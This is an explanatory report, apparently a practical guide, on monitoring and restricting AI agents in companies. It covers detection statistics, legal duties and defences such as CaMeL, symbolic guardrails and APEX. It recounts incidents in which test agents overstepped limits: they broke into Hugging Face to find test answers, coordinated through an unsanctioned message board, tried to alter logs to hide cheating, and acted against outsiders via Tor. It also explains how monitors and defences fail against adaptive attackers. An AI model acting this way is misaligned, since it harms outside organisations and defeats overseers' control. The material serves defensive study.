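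In the office, the policy engine holds the assistant's attempt to email the file at 10:14:36. Software takes the snapshot, revokes the assistant's access to email, customer records and the payment account, and sends incoming messages to the clerks. An investigator then reads the log entry, finds the hidden text in the email and confirms from the mail server's records that the file never left. The investigator also searches for other messages with the same text, because the attacker may have sent several. Once there is a copy of the evidence, the investigator deletes the exported file.

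Before restoring the assistant, the company has to remove the email and any notes the assistant made from it. It should also fix the vulnerability, for example by allowing exports only when the marketing manager requests them. AWS recommends that more than one person approve the restoration, and that companies test the whole procedure every three months.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging and monitoring for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Organisations that use a system must also monitor its operation according to the provider's instructions and report serious incidents. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that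 the people overseeing them can detect and deal with anomalies, though it doesn't prescribe a method. Article 72 requires providers to keep monitoring a system's performance after it goes on the market.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

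The office assistant probably isn't high-risk while it only answers customers and pays invoices. If the company also used it to screen job applications, these duties would probably apply to that work.

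## How well does monitoring work, and where does it fail?

In July 2026, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute each took days to notice that agents they were testing had targeted outsiders on the real internet. Both organisations employ specialists in this kind of risk, so an ordinary company should not expect its monitoring to catch everything. Published tests of monitors show mixed results, and the better results mostly come from tests without an attacker who adapts.

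### Detection rates in published tests

The reviewer in Anthropic's auto mode caught 83% of Claude's overreach in real work. But Machine Heart reported a test with ambiguous requests in which the reviewer caught only 19% of the actions it should have stopped.

In Shavit's results, checking tool calls against a plan caught far more hijacked sessions than detectors of unusual behaviour did. A hijacked agent may need only one or two extra calls, which barely change the averages that such detectors measure.

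None of these tests had an attacker who could adapt. Anthropic counted Claude's own overreach, the ambiguous requests were not attacks, and Shavit replayed recordings. MELON, the defence that runs each task twice, did face adaptive attackers, and those who knew its design nearly always got past it. The higher figures are a rough guide to how often a monitor catches mistakes and careless attackers, but a poor guide to how often it catches determined ones.

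### Nine real alarms among a thousand false ones

A monitor can catch most harmful actions and still be unusable, because harmful actions are rare and false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose a large company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful. If its monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, it will raise about nine real alarms and 1,000 false ones a day.

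If N is the number of actions, h the number of harmful ones, t the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

ht / (ht + (N − h)f).

Of the 1,009 alarms, 9 (about 0.9%) are for harmful actions. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the company needs ten or eleven people working full-time to find those nine.

Now suppose the company monitors only the 10,000 sensitive actions, such as payments, exports and messages to outsiders, and all ten harmful actions are among them.

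| | Monitor all 1,000,000 actions | Monitor 10,000 sensitive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 47% |
| Time to check them | 84 hours | About 1.6 hours |

Restricting agents makes monitoring workable. If most of a company's agents can't make payments, export data or write to outsiders, few actions need close attention. One person can then check the monitor's alarms in a morning, even though the monitor is no more accurate.

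The comparison slightly overstates the narrower monitor's advantage. Harmless payments look more like fraudulent payments than harmless calendar entries do, so the false-positive rate among sensitive actions may be higher. At 1%, the company would have about 100 false alarms a day, which is still far fewer than 1,000. The calculation also assumes the company has classified its agents' actions correctly. If three of the ten harmful actions used a tool the company had wrongly classified as harmless, the narrower monitor would catch about six.

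A company could try to improve the monitor instead. To check all million actions with only ten false alarms a day, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. A tester would have to run about 300,000 harmless actions without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

Alternatively, a second model could check the alarms. If it dismissed 95% of the false ones and kept 90% of the real ones, staff would receive about 50 false alarms and eight real ones a day. This works less well if the same attacks work against both models.

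A small office has a milder version of the problem. If its assistant takes 2,000 actions a day, the same monitor raises two false alarms a day, or about 500 in a working year. If there is one real attack a year, the clerk will have dismissed hundreds of false alarms before it, and may dismiss the real alarm too.

### Why rates from real deployments are scarce

NIST considers it crucial to monitor AI systems after deployment because their behaviour is variable and unpredictable. Its researchers held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and participants from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring problems that came up.

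It is hard to measure how well a monitor works, because calculating its detection rate requires knowing how many harmful actions it missed, and a company usually doesn't know. Rao and colleagues report that reliable labels for what a deployed system did are often late, expensive or unavailable. Checking a random sample doesn't help much when harm is rare. If a monitor has missed one harmful action among a million, someone who inspects 1,000 of those actions at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it.

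The company can plant harmless imitations of attacks and count how many the monitor catches. This gives a detection rate for those imitations, but a real attacker may attack differently.

Workshop participants also complained that monitoring had no agreed standards, that it was often unclear what to measure, and that logs were scattered across many systems. Human reviewers struggle to keep pace as a company adds users. Closer monitoring costs money and can expose private data. Companies have little incentive to tell others about their failures. One participant said it was unclear what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly.

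The report collects opinions and earlier research, so it can't show which of these problems causes the most harm. Its workshops took place in April and May 2025, before companies had much experience with agents. But the participant's question about what to do with an anomaly mattered a great deal at OpenAI a year later.

### OpenAI's missed warnings

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had no direct internet access but could use an internal service that supplied software packages. They left messages for one another in that service and eventually reached the internet through it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that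 about 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, the period that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine.

People and monitoring software noticed parts of this several times.

| Date | What someone noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents kept their access to the package service |
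| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network | Staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the package service failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual requests linked to the service's accounts | OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
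| 20 July | Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had already replaced two credentials that OpenAI had found | OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, more than six weeks after the first sighting and two weeks after the first alert from the monitoring tool. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

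Detection worked better than this outcome suggests. The tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff correctly identified the test responsible. They probably took the alert less seriously because agents normally scan networks in hacking tests. On 5 July they found a serious compromise and repaired it within two days, but the leaders responsible for incidents still did not grasp how important the message board was. A better detector would not have solved this problem, because someone still needed to ask why separate agents were cooperating and keep the tests switched off until there was an answer.

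The delay also meant that messages left by earlier models could benefit a new, highly persistent model, which OpenAI began training on 11 June. This account comes from Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference.

OpenAI learned of its own part in the breach almost by accident. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. Three days later OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about credentials it had found in its own investigation, and the two companies realised they were looking at the same incident.

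### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company uses a language model to separate real threats from everyday noise in its security signals, and a combination of several signals revealed the attack. This is a practical example of using a second model to reduce false alarms, but Hugging Face gives no figures for missed attacks or remaining false alarms.

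The agents moved through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

The security company Kaspersky is more critical in *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*. It says that Hugging Face's defences blocked numerous attempts over several days, but nobody paid attention. Monitoring systems often log a blocked attempt as routine because the defence worked. But an attacker who has failed forty times may succeed on the next attempt, so a run of blocked attempts should trigger a separate alarm. The office assistant's policy engine could raise one if, say, it refused five payments to new accounts in an hour.

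Hugging Face used language models to investigate more than 17,000 recorded events. It says this took hours, when such work would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator's material from an attacker's, so it switched to an open model on its own computers. A company that plans to rely on AI to investigate incidents should test beforehand whether its chosen model will accept such material.

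### Would OpenAI's new monitors have caught it?

OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The system reads agents' reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI had used such monitoring before, mainly on its staff's programming agents, but not widely on research like this.

OpenAI also ran Codex's automated reviewer on records of the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

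These claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them after it knew what to look for, which it acknowledges made this kind of behaviour easier to find in old records. It also gives no detection or false-positive rates. A fairer test would use incidents that its staff had not seen when they built the monitor. An extra alert might not have been enough anyway, given how OpenAI responded to the ones it had.

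OpenAI's change to its procedures may therefore matter more than the new monitor. The most severe alerts now go to staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the responders on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue. A company could hardly apply the rule to 1,000 false alarms a day, so the rule also depends on reserving alerts for a small number of serious actions.

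Some of OpenAI's findings suggest concentrating monitoring on long runs at tasks that appear impossible. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Watching long runs on apparently impossible tasks would have covered much of the trouble with far less monitoring. The office equivalent might be an AI assistant that keeps retrying after an error.

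Prevention can also make alarms less informative. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's standard instructions and software for customers reduced a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. In the earlier example, a 100-fold reduction would leave one harmful action every ten days, but the monitor would still raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. The company would be much safer, but its staff would have even less reason to take any given alarm seriously.

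### The UK institute's 122 test runs

The UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its misuse safeguards turned off, took the other two.

CyberScoop reports that on 28 July the institute noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The institute says it contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. But the activity began on 25 July, according to the technical paper Willison quotes, so some of it may have gone unnoticed for up to three days. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

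An hour is a good response time, but it covers only the period after discovery. A company that reports how fast it contains incidents should also report how long they had gone undetected.

Harmful behaviour was common in this exercise, occurring in about 8% of runs. The monitor from the earlier calculation, applied to whole runs, would catch nine of the ten harmful runs and have about a one in nine chance of raising any false alarms. Worry about false alarms is therefore a poor reason to ignore an alarm during a hacking test, though it is a much better reason in an office where almost everything the assistant does is harmless.

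The signal that revealed these agents, Tor traffic, was also simple. An office assistant has no reason to use Tor, so its company can block it and raise an alarm at any attempt to use it.

### Harm that is complete before the alert

Agents can do a lot while people investigate an alert. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its last alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. By 14:43, agents had started reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring, so a company should keep them where its agents can't reach them.

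At Hugging Face, agents went from controlling one program to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours, so someone reviewing the logs once a day might not have noticed any of it until it was over.

A longer attack gives a monitor more chances to catch it, just as repeated attempts give an attacker more chances to get past a filter. If a monitor has a 20% chance of detecting each step, independently of the others, it has an 89% chance of catching a ten-step attack. The chance is lower if the steps are alike, because a monitor that misses one kind of action may miss every repetition of it.

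The office assistant's greatest risks involve very few steps. It can read an email and send out a customer's details in seconds, so the monitor has only one or two chances to catch it and a person has no time to respond. The company has to hold such messages automatically while the monitor checks them. For slower thefts, an alert after the first few records are taken can still prevent most of the loss.

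Discovering a problem late still has some value, because the company can warn the people affected and fix the weakness, but that value declines with time. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, went unnoticed for about two months.

### Misuse under the agent's own identity

Monitoring systems are good at spotting outsiders who try to log in, but a misdirected agent's actions look legitimate in the logs, as in the six agencies' procurement scenario. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends watching for machine accounts that behave "like a very fast, very tireless human". But speed alone is a weak signal because agents normally work fast.

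OpenAI's agents built their first message board using credentials that OpenAI had given them to fetch software, without exploiting any flaw. Many agents shared the same credentials. If a log records only a shared credential, people reading it can't tell which agent wrote a message, or that a thousand agents are talking to each other. At Hugging Face, the agents used credentials that real users had accidentally published, so their early activity could look like those users' own.

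Records of an agent's actions would be easier to interpret if each session had its own short-lived credential. If an AI office assistant uses one credential for answering customers and another for paying invoices, a payment request from a customer-service session is easy to spot.

This doesn't help when the assistant misuses a credential during the kind of task the credential is meant for. If the assistant pays a fraudster impersonating Harlow Print, the log will show an authorised assistant paying an invoice in an invoice session.

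### Can a monitor rely on an agent's reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this text for signs of trouble. This proved useful at OpenAI, which found that agents that tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating were very explicit about it in their reasoning. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its monitors used.

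But OpenAI found many of these cases by searching the reasoning text. An agent that cheated without writing about it would have been harder to find, so the finding can't show how often agents did this. Training could also make the text less revealing, because a model that loses reward for writing about cheating might learn to keep cheating without mentioning it.

Rao and colleagues list deception as the one difficulty specific to monitoring security. Some researchers they cite warn that a model might behave well when it detects monitoring and pursue other aims when it expects to go unnoticed. Others think monitoring a model's reasoning is promising but needs more research. Keeping that reasoning informative might also require a developer to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model.

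Honest reasoning can also mislead a monitor. If the office assistant accepts a supplier's new account number because of a forged approval, its reasoning will read just as it would for a real change. The assistant has no bad intention for the text to reveal, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would let the payment through.

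## What do the restrictions cost, and when could they be lifted?

A company that forbids its AI office assistant to send email has to pay someone else to send it. How much work a restriction leaves undone depends heavily on its design. *APEX* (2026) tested one agent with several defences on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks such as banking and office work. With no defence and no attacker, the agent completed 86 of the 97 tasks. With Tool Filter, which gives the agent only the tools that a model picks for the task beforehand, it completed 21.

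Tool Filter was nearly useless, although it stopped all but one of 629 attacks. This supports Zhu and colleagues' doubt that anyone can work out in advance which tools an open-ended request needs. A model that chose tools better would presumably complete more tasks.

The loss can also vary between sets of tasks. With Progent, which checks tool calls against written rules, the agent completed only one fewer task on AgentDojo, but on another set, ASB-OPI, the share of tasks it completed fell from 88% to 53%.

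Some of the lost capability is deliberate. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes 11 researchers whose secure designs explicitly prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. But many companies buy an agent instead of ordinary software because it can handle requests that nobody planned for.

Approvals take time. Suppose the office assistant drafts 200 replies a day and a clerk spends 30 seconds checking each one, for a total of 100 minutes. If the clerk accepts 97% of them, as Claude Code's users did with permission requests, the clerk spends about 97 of those minutes on replies that need no change. The assistant may still be worth having. If writing each reply by hand takes three minutes, the assistant saves more than eight hours of work a day even with the checks.

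Staff who find the assistant too limited may turn to tools the company hasn't approved. A clerk could paste a customer's record into a personal chatbot account, where the company can't log or control what happens to it. Many Claude Code users wrote rules to skip approval requests, which suggests that people work around restrictions that slow them down. This is only indirect evidence, because those users were loosening restrictions on a tool they were allowed to use. A company should still offer staff an approved way to do a common task before it blocks the convenient one.

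### Is the advice too strict or too lax?

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) argue that companies could safely use many specialised agents now. For example, an airline's booking agent has a fixed job and a few tools, so its developers can list what it must never do and enforce most of the list with ordinary code. They think general-purpose agents, which can browse the web or run any command, are still too risky. On this view, advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is too strict because it treats both kinds alike.

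Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, also want restrictions to vary with the risk. They would let an agent read openly available data after a basic check, ask the user to confirm changes based on untrusted data, and require stronger approval for payments and outgoing email. The proposal is reasonable, but they did not test it on agents, so there is no evidence of how much work it would save.

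The AI Now Institute thinks the advice is too lax, and Hong and colleagues' results give some support to its distrust of models. In their airline test, replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 cut the share of runs in which the agent broke a rule from 52% to 20%. That is a big improvement, but no airline could accept an agent that breaks a rule in a fifth of runs. The institute's main argument is that nobody can repair the flaw within the model, but this argument has less force against a defence that works outside the model and assumes that an attacker may control the model.

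### How far do organisations follow the advice?

Many organisations seem to only partly follow the recommendation to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies open their own guidance by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". Such uses hardly fit the recommendation.

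Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) claims that most agents in production rely on either a defensive instruction in the prompt or a home-made list of permitted actions. Microsoft was announcing an alternative to both, so it had a reason to stress their weaknesses. If the claim is right, many companies rely on the model itself to follow the restrictions they set.

Some developers give agents wide access and try to contain the damage. ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines* summarises Anthropic's account of doing this in its products with sandboxes, controls on outgoing traffic and software that screens content. Anthropic still had security incidents, including one type in which data left through approved domains.

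### What would a better defence have to show?

A defence would be enough if it stopped the model from taking forbidden actions, even if malicious emails could still fool the model. Its developers would have to show that it does this under adaptive attacks, preferably in tests run by other people. They would also have to report how many ordinary tasks the agent can still do, because a defence could also prevent attacks by blocking useful work.

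One good test result would not justify lifting the restrictions for every later version of an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that existing evaluations only partly reflect real conditions, and that their results can change with small differences in wording. They recommend testing an agent with different tools, models and levels of autonomy, both with and without other agents present.

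CaMeL, symbolic guardrails and APEX all try to meet this standard by putting control outside the model that reads untrusted content.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. It builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). That design divides the work between two language models. One plans the task but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools.

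Suppose a clerk asks the office assistant to pay the invoice that Harlow Print sent today:

1. The planning model sees only the clerk's request. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It gives the email to the second model, which returns the amount and account number in a fixed format.
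3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Any value derived from untrusted text is also untrusted.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules. It might pay an account number from the supplier database automatically, but ask the clerk about one that came from an email.

If the email contains an instruction to send out the customer list, the list isn't sent, because the program has no step for sending it. The attacker can still make the second model return a false account number. Willison's original design would have used that number for the payment, whereas CaMeL labels it as untrusted.

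CaMeL can also be less restrictive than a system that labels a whole session as untrusted. Because the planning model hasn't read the email, the interpreter can treat the account number as untrusted without restricting the assistant's other actions.

*APEX* reports that seven of 629 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against CaMeL, compared with 107 against the undefended agent. CaMeL did worse on ASB-OPI, where 14% of attacks succeeded. On a subset of ASB-OPI, an attack program that revised its instructions raised the success rate from 11% to 26%. The researchers had designed a competing defence, and CaMeL's protection depends on the rules its operator writes, but these results still show that its guarantees don't make it immune to attack.

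*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a different defence that works outside the model. An adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for fixed attacks. The result is preliminary and hasn't been peer-reviewed. It may also reflect a weak adaptive attack more than a strong defence, since a capable attacker could have reused the fixed attacks that worked.

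CaMeL reduced the number of AgentDojo tasks completed from 86 to 74. Tallam and Miller say that it also roughly doubles the number of calls to language models, and that a company with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicate and inconsistent rules. Willison worries about users having to write security rules at all, because he says he still hasn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud after two decades of working on application security.

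CaMeL also checks a rule only when the relevant tool call comes up, so a long job can fail at its last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before the job starts. If the software finds a path through the plan that would break a rule, it describes that path to the planning model, which then revises the plan. The software can also enforce rules about a complete job, such as requiring the agent to eventually close every incident ticket it opens. It may reject some safe plans because it uses a simplified model of loops.

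Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen lose more of their usefulness. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planning model prepare for everything that might appear, because it couldn't see the screen. Its plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that could see the screen as they worked.

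An attacker could also choose which branch of such a plan the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. The researchers had left out CaMeL's rules about data because "click here" has no fixed meaning that a rule could check.

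Even with rules, an email with injected instructions can put false statements into a summary that a clerk reads. Data can also leak indirectly. If a program repeats a harmless web request as many times as a secret number, anyone who counts the requests learns the number.

### Symbolic guardrails

Hong and colleagues use the term "symbolic guardrails" for checks written in ordinary program code, including the kinds a policy engine performs. Before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, for example, code can confirm that the ticket belongs to the customer who asked. Some guardrails force the agent to identify a customer before it uses any other tool, and others replace the agent's wording with a fixed message.

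In one study, symbolic guardrails could enforce 93 of 126 requirements (74%) for three agents, which handled airline bookings, the controls of a car and medical records. Of those 93, 88 needed only simple checks. The medical requirements came from language models because the original test had none, so they may differ from what a hospital would demand.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
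|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With guardrails, no run broke an enforceable rule, because the code rejected every call that would have broken one. The same was true in 50 further medical tasks in which the user tried to manipulate the agent. Without guardrails, the agent broke a rule in 62% of those 50 tasks.

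The restrictions did not make the agents less useful, and the gains for the car and medical agents were unlikely to be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent learns from the error message what it did wrong and tries again, while an unrestricted one finishes with the wrong result. Sohail and Haider saw something similar in their business application.

A guardrail could block the office assistant from paying an invoice whose number matches one the company has already paid. This would prevent a double payment after a reminder, so the method helps with honest mistakes as well as attacks.

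The zero covers only rules that code can check. Guardrails cannot detect whether an agent has made up a fact, and they work poorly for rules that require judgement, such as offering compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it. A developer can sometimes substitute a cruder rule, such as blocking compensation until the customer has typed the word "compensation".

General-purpose agents benefit least, because nobody can list everything they must not do. Hong and colleagues reviewed 55 safety tests for such agents and found only one with rules precise enough to check, and those rules applied to individual tasks.

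### APEX

In APEX, a model turns the user's request into a contract before the agent reads anything untrusted. The contract lists the permitted actions and where each detail of an action may come from. If the clerk asks the assistant to pay Harlow Print's latest invoice, the contract might permit one payment, with the amount from the invoice and the account number from the supplier database, and nothing in the email can change those terms.

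When the agent proposes a payment, APEX tries to derive each detail from its permitted source and refuses the payment if it can't. A "new" account number in the email would fail this check.

APEX also plants decoys. If the email contains an account number the task doesn't need, APEX might replace it with a unique fake. A proposed payment containing the fake shows that the agent used information it had no reason to use, so APEX blocks the payment. It can then hand the rest of the task to a fresh agent that hasn't seen the malicious text.

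In the researchers' own tests, no attack succeeded on five of the six collections, and 0.56% of attacks succeeded on the sixth. They also tested automated attackers that adapted to the defence on parts of three collections, and none succeeded. The agent completed 84 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, two fewer than without a defence.

These are the best results of the three designs, but many earlier defences also looked nearly perfect until outsiders attacked them. There is more reason to expect APEX to hold up than a filter, because it doesn't depend on recognising malicious text, but it does depend on the contract reflecting what the user wanted. A vague request can produce a contract that blocks legitimate work, and a task such as "execute the TODOs in this email" doesn't fit into a contract because the agent's instructions are in the email. "Deal with today's email" would cause the same difficulty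 in the office.

APEX also allows harm that stays within the contract. If a clerk asks the assistant to answer an email using the information in it, an attacker who wrote the email can influence the reply. The researchers have not yet tested APEX on long tasks.

### Are these defences in production use?

Simple checks on tool calls are normal practice in business software, so some companies almost certainly use symbolic guardrails under other names. CaMeL and APEX still appear to be research systems, and no company seems to have reported using either for live work.

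The commercial system most similar to CaMeL is probably FIDES, which Microsoft released in its Agent Framework on 20 May 2026. It labels content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and carries the labels through tool calls. According to Foerster and colleagues, FIDES plans one action at a time and hides the results of tool calls from the planning model. Developers can now build products with it, but its release doesn't show how many have or how well those products withstand attack.

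### A test for lifting a restriction

A company can compare the cost of a restriction with the loss it prevents. If an assistant reads M messages a month, a share a of them carry an attack, each attack succeeds with probability s, and each success costs L, the expected monthly loss is

M × a × s × L.

Suppose the assistant reads 10,000 messages a month, one in 1,000 contains an attack, and 1% of attacks succeed. The company then faces ten attacks a month, and one succeeds every ten months on average.

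| Action without approval | Loss per success | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| Payments under a daily cap | $3,000 | $300 |
| Emails that could disclose customer records | $500,000 | $50,000 |

If approving these payments costs $2,000 a month in staff time, the company should let the assistant make them without approval. If approving the emails also costs $2,000 a month, the company should keep that restriction until the success rate of attacks falls from 1% to 0.04%, or one attack in 2,500.

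Testers would need to run about 7,500 independent attacks without a success to be 95% confident of such a rate. APEX's perfect score on AgentDojo falls well short of that, because no successes in 629 attacks is compatible with a true rate of almost 0.5%, which would mean an expected loss of about $24,000 a month.

The formula leaves out the assistant's own mistakes. To include them, the company should multiply the number of actions the assistant takes by its error rate and the average cost of an error, then add the result. It should also count the harm to customers whose data leaks, even if the company doesn't have to pay for it.

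An average can also obscure the risk of a disastrous loss. If each attack has a 1% chance of succeeding, 120 attacks a year give a 70% chance of at least one disclosure. A company that couldn't survive a $500,000 loss should keep the restriction even if the average loss looks acceptable.

### Why past attack rates are a poor guide

The share of hostile messages depends on what attackers can gain. An email telling the assistant to send money earns an attacker nothing while the assistant can't make payments. Once it can, a 1% chance of stealing $3,000 makes each attempt worth $30 on average, so attackers have good reason to send more emails and improve the wording.

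If the hostile share rose from one in 1,000 to one in 50, and the success rate from 1% to 5%, the expected loss from payments would rise from $300 to $30,000 a month. These figures are invented, and attackers could respond more slowly or on a smaller scale. But a company that measures attacks before it lifts a restriction does so when they are least profitable. It should repeat the calculation with rates ten and a hundred times higher, and keep the restriction if either result no longer favours lifting it.

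A fixed limit on losses, such as a small account that nobody refills, is a safer basis for deciding when to lift the restrictions, because the limit holds no matter how many emails attackers send.

### Expanding authority in stages

The six agencies' advice to expand an agent's access gradually could work as follows in the office. The thresholds are only examples.

| Stage | What the assistant may do alone | Condition for moving to the next stage |
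|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft replies and payments | Staff find serious mistakes in fewer than one in 200 drafts over three months |
| 2 | Pay approved suppliers from an account with a small balance | Six months without a wrong payment, and an outside tester who knows the design cannot redirect one |
| 3 | Send a customer information from that customer's own record | Testing shows that the expected loss from wider access is lower than the cost of approvals |
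| 4 | Answer questions that involve several customers' records | None, and bulk exports stay with staff |

The company would let agents make small payments before letting them send emails containing customer data, because it can limit the loss from a payment. If it ordered these actions by how alarming they sound, it would probably allow payments last.

Operators must also be able to move an agent back to an earlier stage. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can return to one known to behave well. They also recommend that designers or operators, and never the agent, decide when an action needs a person's approval. If the office assistant pays the wrong supplier at stage 2, it should go back to drafting payments until staff have found the cause. An agent given a new model should have to pass the tests again, since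 the old results came from a different system.

### The problem with "until"

A temporary restriction may become permanent if nobody says what would end it. The Berkeley researchers, Meta and the six agencies all present their restrictions as temporary, but none of them sets a threshold for lifting them. Without one, a cautious manager can always say defences aren't good enough yet, and the company keeps requiring approvals it may no longer need.

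The restriction may also disappear without anyone deciding to lift it, as "always allow" permissions build up until the assistant is making payments that nobody agreed it could make alone.

The agencies can reasonably decline to set one number for everybody, because a power station and a print shop face very different losses. They could still specify what evidence counts, such as how many adaptive attacks a defence must withstand and who should run the tests.

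A company can set its own threshold for lifting a restriction. When it imposes one, it should write down which test results would end the restriction, who will decide and when the next review is due. If that date passes without a decision, the restriction should stay in force and the review should go to someone more senior.
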